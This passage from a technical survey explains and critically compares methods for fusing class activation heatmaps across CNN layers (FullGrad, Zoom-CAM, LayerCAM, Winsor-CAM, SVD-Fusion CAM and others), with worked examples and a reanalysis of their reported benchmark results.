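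Draelos and Carin therefore prove a guarantee about cells, not pixels. A cell can contribute exactly 8 to the score without the pixels drawn under it contributing 8. Upsampling is often acceptable, as they argue, because convolutional networks typically preserve the spatial arrangement of the image. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field tend to affect the cell more than those at its edge, since more paths through the network start from them. But this is only a tendency, and a theorem about the last layer doesn't make it a guarantee about pixels. In very deep networks, the receptive field of a final cell can be larger than the whole image, in which case even a perfect map of cells rules out no pixel.

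The gap between cells and pixels narrows at earlier layers, where receptive fields are smaller, and disappears at the image. Element-wise weighting applied to the image is the known method gradient times input, which Draelos and Carin reject because its maps are too noisy to distinguish one class from another. The identity behind XGrad-CAM also becomes less useful at earlier layers. Fu and colleagues found that in VGG-16 the bias term $\epsilon$, the part of the score that belongs to no cell, is small at the last layer and large in the shallow ones.

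## Combining maps from several layers

Layer fusion merges heatmaps from several depths into one, aiming to get class information from the late layers and position from the early ones. A method has to weight the activations in each layer, scale the maps to a common size and range, and merge them. The scaling largely determines whether the values in the final map still relate to the class score.

### Adding up Grad-CAM maps

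The simplest design computes a Grad-CAM map at each layer, enlarges the maps to one size and adds them. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, did this to restore the detail that the last layer lacks. Written as an average over $n$ layers, the fused map is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} U\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_l^k A_l^k\Big)\Big)$$

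where $A_l^k$ is channel $k$ of layer $l$, $\alpha_l^k$ is its mean gradient and $U$ is upsampling. The ReLU discards negative cells separately at each layer, so evidence against the class at one depth can't offset evidence for it at another. Nothing in the formula brings the layers to a common range. If one layer's map has values up to 10 and another's only up to 0.1, the second hardly affects the result, although both have the same nominal weight.

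It's hard to tell from Meng and colleagues' paper how much the extra layers help, because its main idea is to replace a 20-class network with several two-class networks (cat or chair, cat or bottle) and average their maps. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, ordinary Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 0.272. Averaging the maps from all 19 comparison classes raised it to 0.352. Using only the best three raised it to 0.401, but Meng and colleagues picked those classes by how well their maps overlapped with the annotations. These gains come from the choice of classes, and the maps explain the newly trained two-class networks rather than the original 20-class network.

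### FullGrad and the biases

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) introduces FullGrad, which uses the intermediate layers to collect the parts of the class score that a gradient with respect to the image leaves out.

They start with a ReLU network that has no biases. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every activation and therefore the class score, and in general $f(t\mathbf{x}) = t f(\mathbf{x})$ for any positive $t$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

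$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

so gradient times input adds up exactly to the score. Biases spoil this because they stay the same when the input doubles. Srinivas and Fleuret get around the problem by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the first result applies to it:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

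The function $f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 1) - 2$ has a score of 7 at $x = 1$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is 6, so the input contributes $6 \times 1 = 6$. The inner bias of 1 has a gradient of 3 and contributes 3, and the outer bias contributes $-2$. The three contributions add up to 7.

In the case where HiResCAM failed, a score of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$ with $a = 3$, FullGrad credits the whole score of 1 to the outer bias. Its attributions now sum correctly to the score, but that bias has no position in the image, so a heatmap still cannot show it.

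A convolutional filter adds the same bias at every cell, but the gradient differs from cell to cell, so the bias contributions form a grid that one can display like a feature map. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages stored during training, also acts as an implicit bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

To get one heatmap, they add the grids from all convolutional layers to the map of gradient times input:

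$$S = \psi\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f \odot \mathbf{x}\big) + \sum_l \sum_k \psi\big(f^b_{l,k}\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two grids cell by cell, $f^b_{l,k}$ is the grid of bias contributions for channel $k$ of layer $l$, and $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales the grid to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it. Because $\psi$ rescales each channel separately, a channel that contributed almost nothing can be as bright as one that contributed most of the score. The absolute value makes evidence against the class count as evidence for it. In the example above, the parts would become 6, 3 and 2, which add up to 11. The formula also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers. The full set of gradients therefore decomposes the score exactly, but the heatmap is an approximation, as Srinivas and Fleuret stress.

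The FullGrad paper tested its heatmap on ImageNet by blacking out the lowest-ranked pixels and measuring how much the network's output changed. The more usual test removes the top-ranked pixels, but when the paper tried it, several methods did about as well as random removal, because scattered black pixels disrupt the network's output by themselves. Removing the pixels FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than removing those ranked lowest by Grad-CAM or by three methods based on input gradients. A second experiment removed the top-ranked pixels from every image in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell most when FullGrad's ranking was used.

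Taking the absolute value improved results on the two main tests, but a version that kept the signs did much better at choosing which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose post-processing that suits the application.

### Zoom-CAM and LayerCAM

Element-wise weighting keeps the differences between cells that Grad-CAM averages away at early layers, so it is a natural basis for fusion. Zoom-CAM, the method of Shi, Khademi and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom-CAM*, computes at each layer, up to a constant factor,

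$$L_l(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g_l^k(p)\,A_l^k(p)\Big)$$

where $g_l^k(p)$ is the gradient of the class score at cell $p$ of channel $k$. This is the HiResCAM map followed by a ReLU. Zoom-CAM then stretches each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the smaller of two maps to the size of the larger and keeps the higher value at each position. On VGG-16 it merges all 13 convolutional layers in this way. Shi and colleagues also tried averaging, which smoothed the result too much for their purpose.

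When maps are merged by taking their maximum, one layer's map can't remove what another highlights. If the last layer's map highlights a dog and the grass around it, the grass stays highlighted even if a finer map is blank there. At any threshold, the merged map highlights at least everything that the last layer's rescaled map did, apart from small effects of repeated rescaling. Merging can add a small object that the last layer missed, but it can also add noise from an early layer at full brightness.

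On ImageNet, Zoom-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 59.11%, compared with 61.95% for Grad-CAM. The top-5 errors were 48.64% and 52.35%. Shi and colleagues drew bounding boxes by thresholding the maps at 25% of the maximum for Zoom-CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM, so some of the difference may come from the thresholds. When they used one layer at a time, the last layer gave the lowest error, but adding earlier layers reduced the error further.

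Shi and colleagues wanted to use Zoom-CAM to produce training labels for segmentation models without having people outline objects. On PASCAL VOC, Zoom-CAM's labels had a mean IoU of 38.8%, compared with 37.1% for Grad-CAM and 38.2% for Score-CAM. A segmentation model trained on Zoom-CAM's labels reached 64.6%, compared with 63.5% for one trained on labels from the original CAM. For this use, it doesn't matter whether the classifier relied on the highlighted pixels, and they left tests of faithfulness to later work.

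LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also aims at localisation, and collects it from coarse to fine across the layers. It differs from Zoom-CAM mainly in dropping negative gradients before it adds up the channels. In the notation above, the formula that *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) gives for it is

$$L_l(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_l^k(p)\big)\,A_l^k(p)\Big)$$

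Suppose two channels both have an activation of 2 at some cell, with gradients of 3 and -3. Their contributions cancel, and Zoom-CAM gives the cell a value of 0. LayerCAM gives it 6. Its maps therefore tend to cover more of an object, including places where the evidence is mixed, but a high value no longer means that the cell raises the score on balance. (If the layer's activations have already passed through a ReLU, the outer ReLU in the formula does nothing, because no negative terms remain.)

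Values in shallow maps tend to be small, so LayerCAM boosts them before fusion. It divides a shallow map by its maximum, multiplies by a constant $\gamma$ and applies the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off:

$$\hat{L}_l(p) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\gamma\,L_l(p)}{\max_q L_l(q)}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a cell at 20% of the maximum becomes 0.38 and the maximum becomes 0.96, so the weak cell rises from a fifth of the peak to about two fifths. LayerCAM then takes the element-wise maximum across layers, as Zoom-CAM does.

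Within each layer, both methods still give zero to any cell that cannot affect the score, as HiResCAM does. Fusion weakens this property because the merged map is zero at a pixel only if every layer's enlarged map is zero there. A positive value from a coarse map therefore overrides a correct zero in a fine one. The same holds for a weighted sum of non-negative maps. *Poly-CAM* (2022) also merges several layers but avoids gradients to keep their noise out of the map. SVD-Fusion CAM, by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, includes a criterion for predicting when fusion is needed.

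### Winsor-CAM in six steps

The methods so far treat all layers alike after rescaling their maps. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each layer its own weight and limits how far any one layer can dominate. The name comes from winsorisation, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with a less extreme cut-off. The user sets the cut-off as a percentile $p$ between 0 and 100.

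1. Compute the ordinary Grad-CAM map $L_l$, including its ReLU, at every convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge every map to the size of the largest one.
3. Give each layer an importance score, the average of the weights of its $C_l$ channels, with negative averages set to zero: $\Gamma_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\frac{1}{C_l}\sum_k \alpha_l^k\big)$. A variant uses the largest channel weight in place of the average.
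4. Find the $p$-th percentile $T$ of the positive scores and lower any score above it to $T$, which gives $\Gamma_l^{\text{win}} = \min(\Gamma_l, T)$.
5. Rescale the positive scores with $w_l = 0.1 + 0.9\,\dfrac{\Gamma_l^{\text{win}} - \Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\max} - \Gamma_{\min}}$, where $\Gamma_{\min}$ and $\Gamma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest positive scores before clipping. Layers with a score of zero keep a weight of zero.
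6. Add the enlarged maps, each multiplied by its layer's weight: $L = \sum_l w_l\,U(L_l)$.

For example, five layers might have average channel weights of -1, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The first layer is excluded because its score is negative. At $p = 100$ nothing is clipped, and the other four layers get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, so the last one dominates. At $p = 50$ the cut-off is 2.5 and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25. At $p = 0$ all four scores are clipped to 1 and every weight is 0.1, so the result is proportional to a plain average of these four layers.

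Winsor-CAM never rescales the individual maps, so a layer whose map has large values can still dominate after clipping. A layer with one channel weight of 5 and another of -5 gets an importance score of zero and drops out, though both channels strongly affect the class. The score also depends on the scale of a layer's activations. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The gradients at that layer become ten times smaller, which offsets the larger activations, so its Grad-CAM map stays the same. But its importance score uses only gradients, so it falls to a tenth. Two networks that compute the same function and have the same Grad-CAM map at every layer can therefore get different Winsor-CAM maps.

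### How much of Winsor-CAM's gain comes from the percentile

Wall and colleagues tested Winsor-CAM on 928 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, each containing objects of only one class. They fine-tuned six networks for the 20 classes and reported results separately for correctly classified images. The results they emphasize are for DenseNet121, on which Winsor-CAM had an IoU of 46.8% and Grad-CAM 39.0%.

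Wall and colleagues got the 46.8% by computing eleven maps per image, with $p$ from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and keeping the one that overlapped best with the human annotation. They chose the best map separately for each of the other measures, so the best IoU and the best deletion score for a photograph may come from different maps. They describe this as a simulation of an expert who adjusts $p$ by hand, and as an upper bound. A real user has no annotation to tune against, and Grad-CAM was scored on only one map per image.

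They also report results using the same percentile for all images. The table compares these with the plain average of all layers, for images that DenseNet121 classified correctly. Centre distance is the distance between the centres of mass of the map and the annotation, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

| Map | IoU (higher is better) | Centre distance (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
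|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.390 | 0.074 | 0.623 | 0.242 |
| FullGrad | 0.433 | 0.072 | 0.588 | 0.251 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.428 | 0.067 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 0 for all images | 0.442 | 0.066 | 0.643 | 0.208 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 50 for all images | 0.445 | 0.065 | 0.640 | 0.211 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 100 for all images | 0.443 | 0.064 | 0.637 | 0.215 |
| Winsor-CAM, best p per image and measure | 0.468 | 0.059 | 0.656 | 0.197 |

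Winsor-CAM's total gain in IoU over Grad-CAM is 0.078. Plain averaging accounts for 0.038 of it. Winsor-CAM at $p = 0$ adds 0.014, which must come from dropping the layers with non-positive scores, since that setting weights all remaining layers equally. The best fixed percentile adds another 0.003, and choosing the percentile for each image using its annotation adds the last 0.023. Clipping therefore makes almost no difference to IoU unless the percentile is tuned for each image. On insertion and deletion, the plain average slightly outperformed Winsor-CAM at every fixed percentile.

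Wall and colleagues point out that even Winsor-CAM's worst fixed percentile did better than FullGrad on all four measures. They also compared Winsor-CAM with LayerCAM, which had an IoU of 0.392. But they applied LayerCAM only to the last layer, so the comparison doesn't test LayerCAM's method of fusing layers.

DenseNet121 is also the most favourable of the six networks. Wall and colleagues chose it for the detailed analysis because Winsor-CAM localised best on it, and it is the only network on which plain averaging had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM. Averaging lowered IoU from 0.354 to 0.334 on ResNet-50 and from 0.398 to 0.280 on EfficientNet-B0. Grad-CAM also slightly beat Winsor-CAM on EfficientNet-B0, even when Winsor-CAM used the best percentile for each image. On DenseNet121, averaging only the layers of the last block gave an IoU of 0.425, and including all the earlier layers raised it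 by only 0.003.

On a second dataset, of colonoscopy images with outlined polyps, Grad-CAM and plain averaging were ranked in opposite order by IoU and deletion score. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's map hardly overlapped with the polyps, with an IoU of 0.081, and averaging raised this to 0.266. But the deletion score was 0.360 for Grad-CAM and 0.786 for the average, meaning that the network's confidence fell much faster when the pixels blacked out first were those ranked highest by Grad-CAM. By this test, the average was worse at finding what the network relied on.

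### What fusion does to the total

Whether fusion preserves completeness depends on what happens to the maps before they meet.

The argument behind FullGrad applies to hidden layers as well as to the image. Treat a layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network. If the rest consists of convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and linear layers without biases, doubling the activations doubles the score, so gradient times activation adds up to the score at that layer too. Write $M_l(p) = \sum_k g_l^k(p)\,A_l^k(p)$ for the signed map, meaning the map before any ReLU. Each signed map adds up to $y$, the class score. Now merge them with weights $\lambda_l$ that add up to one:

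$$\sum_p \sum_l \lambda_l M_l(p) = \sum_l \lambda_l \sum_p M_l(p) = \sum_l \lambda_l\, y = y$$

The weighted average has the same total as each layer's map, provided that enlarging the maps to a common grid preserves their totals. The weights must add up to one because each layer's map accounts for the entire score, so adding two maps would count it twice. FullGrad can use a plain sum because its terms are separate parts of the score.

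This result applies only to methods that use element-wise weighting. Grad-CAM instead averages the gradient over each channel, which generally gives the wrong total at layers where the gradient varies within a channel. Plain averaging across layers and Winsor-CAM therefore usually start from maps with no correct total to preserve.

At layer $l$, the signed map sums to $y - \epsilon_l$, where $y$ is the class score and $\epsilon_l$ is the contribution of all later biases. The fused map therefore sums to $y - \sum_l \lambda_l \epsilon_l$. Fu and colleagues found that $\epsilon_l$ is large in shallow layers, so giving weight to those layers will usually move the total further from the class score.

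Shortcuts are another obstacle, because a layer inside a block misses the signal that bypasses it. In a ResNet, part of the signal skips the convolutions in each block and is added to their output afterwards. If a layer inside the block outputs 1, the shortcut carries 3, and the score is their sum, then gradient times activation at that layer gives 1 instead of 4. The identity holds where the paths have rejoined. DenseNets have a similar problem, since each convolution supplies only some of the channels that later layers receive.

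Even where the identity holds, the usual ReLU and rescaling break it. Suppose two layers have signed maps of (5, -1) and (1, 3) over the same two regions. Both add up to 4, and so does their average, (3, 1), which gives the first region three times as much credit as the second. Applying a ReLU first gives (5, 0) and (1, 3), whose average, (3, 1.5), adds up to 4.5. Rescaling these two maps to run from 0 to 1 then gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5) and their maximum is (1, 1), so the regions tie either way. Rescaling has given the first layer's gap of 5 between the regions the same weight as the second layer's gap of 2.

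Stretching each map to a fixed range has this effect in general, because it gives the same peak to a layer whose map barely varies between regions and to one whose map varies sharply. Dividing by the maximum without first subtracting the minimum distorts the result less. The maps become (1, 0) and (0.33, 1), and their average, about (0.67, 0.5), keeps the regions in the right order.

Ordinary upsampling changes a map's total because it assigns each cell's full value to many pixels. Enlarging a map to 224 by 224 multiplies its total by about 1,024 if it starts at 7 by 7, and by about 256 if it starts at 14 by 14. With equal weights, the coarser layer would then contribute four times as much to the fused total. Dividing each cell's value among its pixels would fix this, but the fusion formulas above don't do so. Zoom-CAM, LayerCAM, Winsor-CAM and the displayed FullGrad map each use a ReLU,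 an absolute value or separate rescaling, so their values would not add up to the class score even in a network without biases. Shi and colleagues state that a Grad-CAM map adds up to the class score, which is true before the ReLU for a bias-free network that ends in global average pooling. Their localisation test used VGG-16, which doesn't end that way.

### Training a classifier on several layers

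Changing the classifier makes it possible to combine layers in a heatmap that still accounts for the classifier's score. In *Predictive and discriminative localization of pathology using high resolution class activation maps*, Shinde et al. (2021) freeze a trained network's convolutional layers, average each channel at several depths and train a new linear classifier on all these averages. Their heatmap, HR-CAM, is the sum of the enlarged channels, each multiplied by its weight in the new classifier.

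The proof for CAM also applies to HR-CAM. The new class score is a weighted sum of channel averages plus a bias. Enlarging a channel leaves its average unchanged or nearly unchanged, depending on how the interpolation treats the borders. The average value of the HR-CAM map before rescaling therefore equals the new score minus its bias. HR-CAM also shares CAM's limitation that the map explains the new classifier, which may rely on early layers in ways that the original did not.

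Shinde et al. tested this on simulated images with abnormalities at known positions. HR-CAM found more of the abnormal pixels than CAM or Grad-CAM, but was not significantly better than CAM at leaving normal pixels blank. The trained weights also show how useful the early layers were for each task. In brain scans of people with and without Parkinson's disease, the weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers, and the maps often separated the left and right halves of a small structure that the other methods merged into one blob. In bone X-rays, the early layers got low weights and HR-CAM looked almost the same as CAM. Shinde et al. think this is because the early layers responded to the letters "L" and "R" printed on the X-rays, which are irrelevant to fractures.

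### Fusing maps from different methods

Other work merges maps from different CAM methods at the same layer. In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) combine Grad-CAM, which they regard as precise but incomplete, with Score-CAM, which covers more of the object but blurs its edges.

Fusion-CAM first sets the lowest 10% of values in the Grad-CAM map to zero. It then multiplies the image by each map in turn, so that only the highlighted parts remain visible, and measures how far the class probability rises above that of a black image. These two rises serve as weights for adding the maps. In the last step, it weights the combined map and the Score-CAM map in the same way and compares them pixel by pixel. If $a$ and $b$ are their values at a pixel, the similarity is $s = 1 - |a - b|$ and the fused value is

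$$s\,\max(a, b) + (1 - s)\,\frac{a + b}{2}$$

The rule takes the maximum where the maps agree and moves slowly towards the average as they diverge. For values between 0 and 1, it simplifies to $\max(a, b) - \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)^2$. Values of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.62, well above their average of 0.5, while 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.755, just below the maximum. The rule is therefore close to a maximum unless the maps disagree badly. Agreement between the maps is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the combined map already contains the Score-CAM map.

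On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the average drop was 13.25% for Fusion-CAM, 20.13% for Score-CAM and 26.32% for Grad-CAM. Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps gave 17.96%, so more than half of Fusion-CAM's improvement over Grad-CAM does not depend on its special rules. Average drop also favours Fusion-CAM because the method sets its weights with nearly the same measurement. On the deletion test, which is more independent, Grad-CAM did slightly better, with 18.23 against 19.26 for Fusion-CAM. On insertion, Fusion-CAM led with 67.12, compared with 61.19 for Grad-CAM. Fusion-CAM took 4.2 seconds per image, almost all of it for Score-CAM, while Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds.

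ADAPT-CAM, an input-adaptive method from Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, fuses several signals within one layer instead of several finished maps. It computes two numbers for each channel. One is $E_k$, the sum of its squared gradients, and the other is $Q_k$, which measures how quickly the gradients change around the current activations. From these it gets a factor

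$$\alpha_k \approx \Big(1 + \lambda\,\frac{Q_k}{E_k}\Big)^{-q}$$

that reduces the influence of channels whose gradients are only valid very close to the current activations. The method multiplies this factor by the positive gradients and by a measure of how much each activation stands out from its neighbours, then sums over cells to get one score per channel. It ranks the channels by score and shrinks the lower-ranked ones exponentially. The final map is the weighted sum of the original channels, lightly smoothed. ADAPT-CAM estimates $\lambda$, $q$, the size of the neighbourhood and the rate of shrinkage separately for each image, which is the sense in which it adapts.

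The final map still has a single weight per channel, so it can highlight cells that the classifier ignores, as other methods of this form did in the experiment with VGG-16's dead zone. Because no weight is negative, no channel can lower the map where its activations are positive.

Sahar and colleagues report the best average on every measure for 500 ImageNet photographs, but the margins vary widely. On DenseNet121, the average drop was 16.8%, compared with 38.9% for Grad-CAM++ and 52.8% for Grad-CAM. The insertion score was 0.582 against 0.578 for Grad-CAM++, a difference much smaller than the standard error of 0.012. The deletion score was 0.089 against 0.092 for Eigen-CAM. The pattern was the same on ResNet-50. A map can also reduce the average drop by covering more of the image, as Cai's warning about such scores suggests.

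The baselines raise a further doubt because they differ widely between studies. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, Cai measured an average drop of 13.8, Dekdegue and colleagues 26.3, and Sahar and colleagues 54.1. Different images and ways of scaling the map may explain some of this variation. But XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM are provably identical at that network's final layer, and both newer studies report clearly different scores for them. Dekdegue and colleagues report 22.5 for XGrad-CAM and 26.3 for Grad-CAM, while Sahar and colleagues report 64.9 and 54.1. A likely explanation is that the maps came from the last convolution, before the final ReLU, where XGrad-CAM's weights can become unstable.

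ADAPT-CAM's transformer results have a similar problem. Sahar and colleagues say they took the patch tokens from the output of ViT-B/16's last block. Those tokens have zero gradient in the standard model, so a gradient-based method would return an empty map. They report good scores for ViT-B/16, so either the model or the layer must have differed from the description.

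## When combining layers helps and when it harms

Adding layers isn't enough by itself to improve a Grad-CAM map. When Wall and colleagues averaged the maps from all layers, IoU fell for most of the networks they tested on photographs. On colonoscopy images, averaging helped two networks and hurt four. The two it helped, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, had last-layer maps that barely overlapped with the polyps, so almost any change would have been an improvement. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues designed SVD-Fusion CAM partly to work out when fusion helps. They argue that it helps if each layer's map has a separate weight for every cell, and if the object is small compared with the cells of the last layer.

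### Finding the main patterns in the gradients

At a layer with $N$ cells and $C$ channels, SVD-Fusion CAM arranges the gradients of the class score in a matrix $G$, with one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces every column with its mean, and HiResCAM uses the matrix as it stands. SVD-Fusion CAM takes a middle course. It applies singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

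$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The vector $u_i$ has one number per cell and $v_i$ has one per channel, so each term is a single spatial pattern that all channels share, up to a factor. The numbers $\sigma_i$ give the strength of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. The method keeps the first $k$ terms, which form a matrix $G_k$, and uses its entries as weights:

$$L(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j G_k[p,j]\,A_j(p)\Big)$$

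Suppose a layer has four cells and two channels, and every activation is 1. The two channels' gradients are (4, 2) at the top-left cell, (-1, 2) at the bottom-right cell and zero elsewhere. HiResCAM returns (6, 0; 0, 1). Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.75 and 1 and returns 1.75 in every cell. The gradient vectors at the two nonzero cells are orthogonal, so each forms a separate pattern. With $k = 1$, SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the stronger pattern, the one at the top-left cell, and returns (6, 0; 0, 0). Truncation concentrates the map on the dominant pattern, but here it also erases a cell that supports the class.

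The proposition behind the method concerns small changes in the activations. If they change by $\Delta A$, the class score changes by roughly $\langle G, \Delta A\rangle$, the sum of every gradient times its activation's change. For a map with fixed weights $W$, the total before the ReLU changes by $\langle W, \Delta A\rangle$. The gap between the two satisfies

$$\big|\langle G, \Delta A\rangle - \langle W, \Delta A\rangle\big| \;\leq\; \lVert G - W\rVert_F\,\lVert \Delta A\rVert_F$$

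where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that $G_k$ makes this bound as small as possible among all weight matrices built from at most $k$ patterns, and that Grad-CAM's bound is never smaller than that of $G_1$.

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of $k$ patterns is closer to $G$ than $G_k$ is. Grad-CAM's weights repeat the same row of channel means in every cell, so they also form a single pattern, which is spatially flat. They can match $G_1$ only if the strongest spatial pattern in the gradients is flat. In the toy example, the distance from $G$ is 4.33 for Grad-CAM and 2.24 for SVD-Fusion CAM.

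The error is zero for HiResCAM, so the proposition gives a reason to prefer SVD-Fusion CAM to Grad-CAM but not to HiResCAM. The truncation is also severe. On photographs, the method keeps one pattern per layer, which typically holds 35% of the sum of squared gradients at the last layer and 13.5% at the finer layer it is fused with. The error bounds at these layers are therefore about 81% and 93%, respectively, of the bound for a blank map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that truncation makes the map less accurate in this sense but more concentrated.

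The proposition also doesn't cover what happens after the ReLU, the rescaling and merging of several layers, or whether the map highlights the object. Completeness is lost too, because the map omits the discarded patterns' contributions (the toy map adds up to 6 instead of 7). But one property of HiResCAM still holds at a single layer. If the score can't depend on a cell, that cell's row is zero in $G$ and remains zero in $G_k$.

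Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and SVD-Fusion CAM all give the same map at the last layer of a ResNet. They differ for the EfficientNets in the experiments below because the maps are taken just before a Swish activation, whose slope varies from cell to cell.

### One fusion rule, two kinds of weights

SVD-Fusion CAM uses at most one layer per grid size, the deepest available, since a second layer with the same grid adds no finer detail. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it, and adds the maps with weights that sum to one.

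Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested it on 859 brain MRI slices with outlined tumours, from the BRISC 2025 dataset, and on 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs with boxes around the objects. They chose the layers, the fusion weights and $k$ using separate training images. The best setting for the scans weighted an 8-by-8 and a 30-by-30 grid equally, with $k = 3$. The best setting for the photographs gave a 7-by-7 grid two thirds of the weight and a 28-by-28 grid one third, with $k = 1$.

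To separate the effect of fusion from the effect of the weights, they applied the same fusion rule to SVD-Grad-CAM, an earlier method that also decomposes gradients but reduces each channel to a single number.

| Images | Weights | Layers | Lift | Pointing game | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | one per channel | last only | 1.63 | 20.49% | 11.71% |
| Brain MRI | one per channel | fused | 1.47 | 18.74% | 10.04% |
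| Brain MRI | one per cell and channel | last only | 2.19 | 25.84% | 14.92% |
| Brain MRI | one per cell and channel | fused | 2.31 | 43.31% | 15.42% |
| Photographs | one per channel | last only | 1.54 | 90.01% | 37.45% |
| Photographs | one per channel | fused | 1.46 | 90.51% | 35.05% |
| Photographs | one per cell and channel | last only | 1.72 | 91.15% | 29.01% |
| Photographs | one per cell and channel | fused | 1.71 | 94.72% | 26.10% |

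On the scans, fusion worsened every score for the single-weight maps but raised the pointing-game score of the spatially weighted maps by 17.5 points. The two weightings differed less on photographs, where fusion raised the pointing-game score and lowered the other two scores for both. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that single-weight maps from different depths blur when averaged, while spatially weighted maps reinforce each other at the peak. However, they tuned the fusion settings for the spatial weights, so the single-weight method might have lost less with layers chosen to suit it.

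Other experiments support the idea that single weights do badly at early layers. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tiled four photographs of different classes into one image and measured how much of a map's positive value fell in the right tile. On all seven networks tested, Grad-CAM localised poorly except near the final layer. Gradient times activation, which keeps a weight for every cell, improved more steadily with depth. But it was also poor at the input and in the middle of the network, because gradients there are noisy, so spatial weights alone don't make an early layer's map good. Blurring the noisy maps helped a great deal on VGG19. On ResNet-18 it did little for gradient times input, which Rao and colleagues attribute to batch normalisation.

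The pattern also appears outside photographs. In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026), LayerCAM's maps did better than Grad-CAM's at the first three of four stages in a ResNet that recognises voices, while Grad-CAM's did better at the last. The test masked the input according to each map, so it didn't depend on human judgments about where the evidence should be.

*Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested fusion directly, using VGG16 on PASCAL VOC. Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 25.31% at the last of the network's five stages and between 10% and 14% at each of the others. Adding up the last three stages lowered the score to 22.84%, and adding up all five lowered it to 21.57%. With LayerCAM, which weights each cell, going from one stage to five raised the score from 26.14% to 30.83%.

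But Dong and colleagues also made fusion work with one weight per channel. They drop the negative gradients before averaging, so that a channel's weight reflects only the places where it supports the class. With this change, going from one stage to five raised the score slightly, from 26.23% to 26.87%. Also dropping the weakest fifth of the positive gradients raised it to 28.34%. On photographs of industrial surface defects, the same approach reached 35.37%, compared with 28.92% for five-stage LayerCAM. Using one weight per channel therefore makes fusion less effective, at least on VOC, but filtering the gradients before averaging can overcome this.

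### Counting the cells an object covers

The second condition is about size. An object that covers a share $\rho$ of the image covers about

$$n = \rho \times N$$

cells of a layer with $N$ cells. Pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of a scan on average. On the 8-by-8 grid that is 0.0141 × 64, or 0.90 cells, and on the 30-by-30 grid it is 12.7. A map has only one value per cell, so no choice of weights can show where inside a single cell a tumour lies. The count needs no heatmap, only a rough idea of how large the objects are.

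Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues say a finer layer becomes necessary when an object covers fewer than about four cells of the coarse map. After bilinear enlargement, the map's highest point lies at the centre of a cell, so the pointing game can score a hit only if the object contains that centre. A small object may fall between centres. They argue that the object should span two cells in each direction, four in total, because an interval two cells long contains a centre wherever it starts. They extend the requirement to the step between layers, where each coarse cell merges a 2-by-2 block of finer cells.

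They call this a geometric argument rather than a theorem, since real objects aren't rectangles aligned with the grid. Another gap is that an interval one cell long already contains a cell centre wherever it starts. Two cells guarantee that a whole cell lies inside the object, which is a reasonable but stricter requirement. The number four is better treated as a rule of thumb that needs testing.

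| Tumour | Share of scan | Cells, 8 by 8 | Cells, 30 by 30 | Pointing game, last layer | Pointing game, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary | 1.41% | 0.90 | 12.7 | 7.3% | 27.7% |
| Glioma | 3.86% | 2.47 | 34.7 | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 2.98 | 41.9 | 53.4% | 75.1% |

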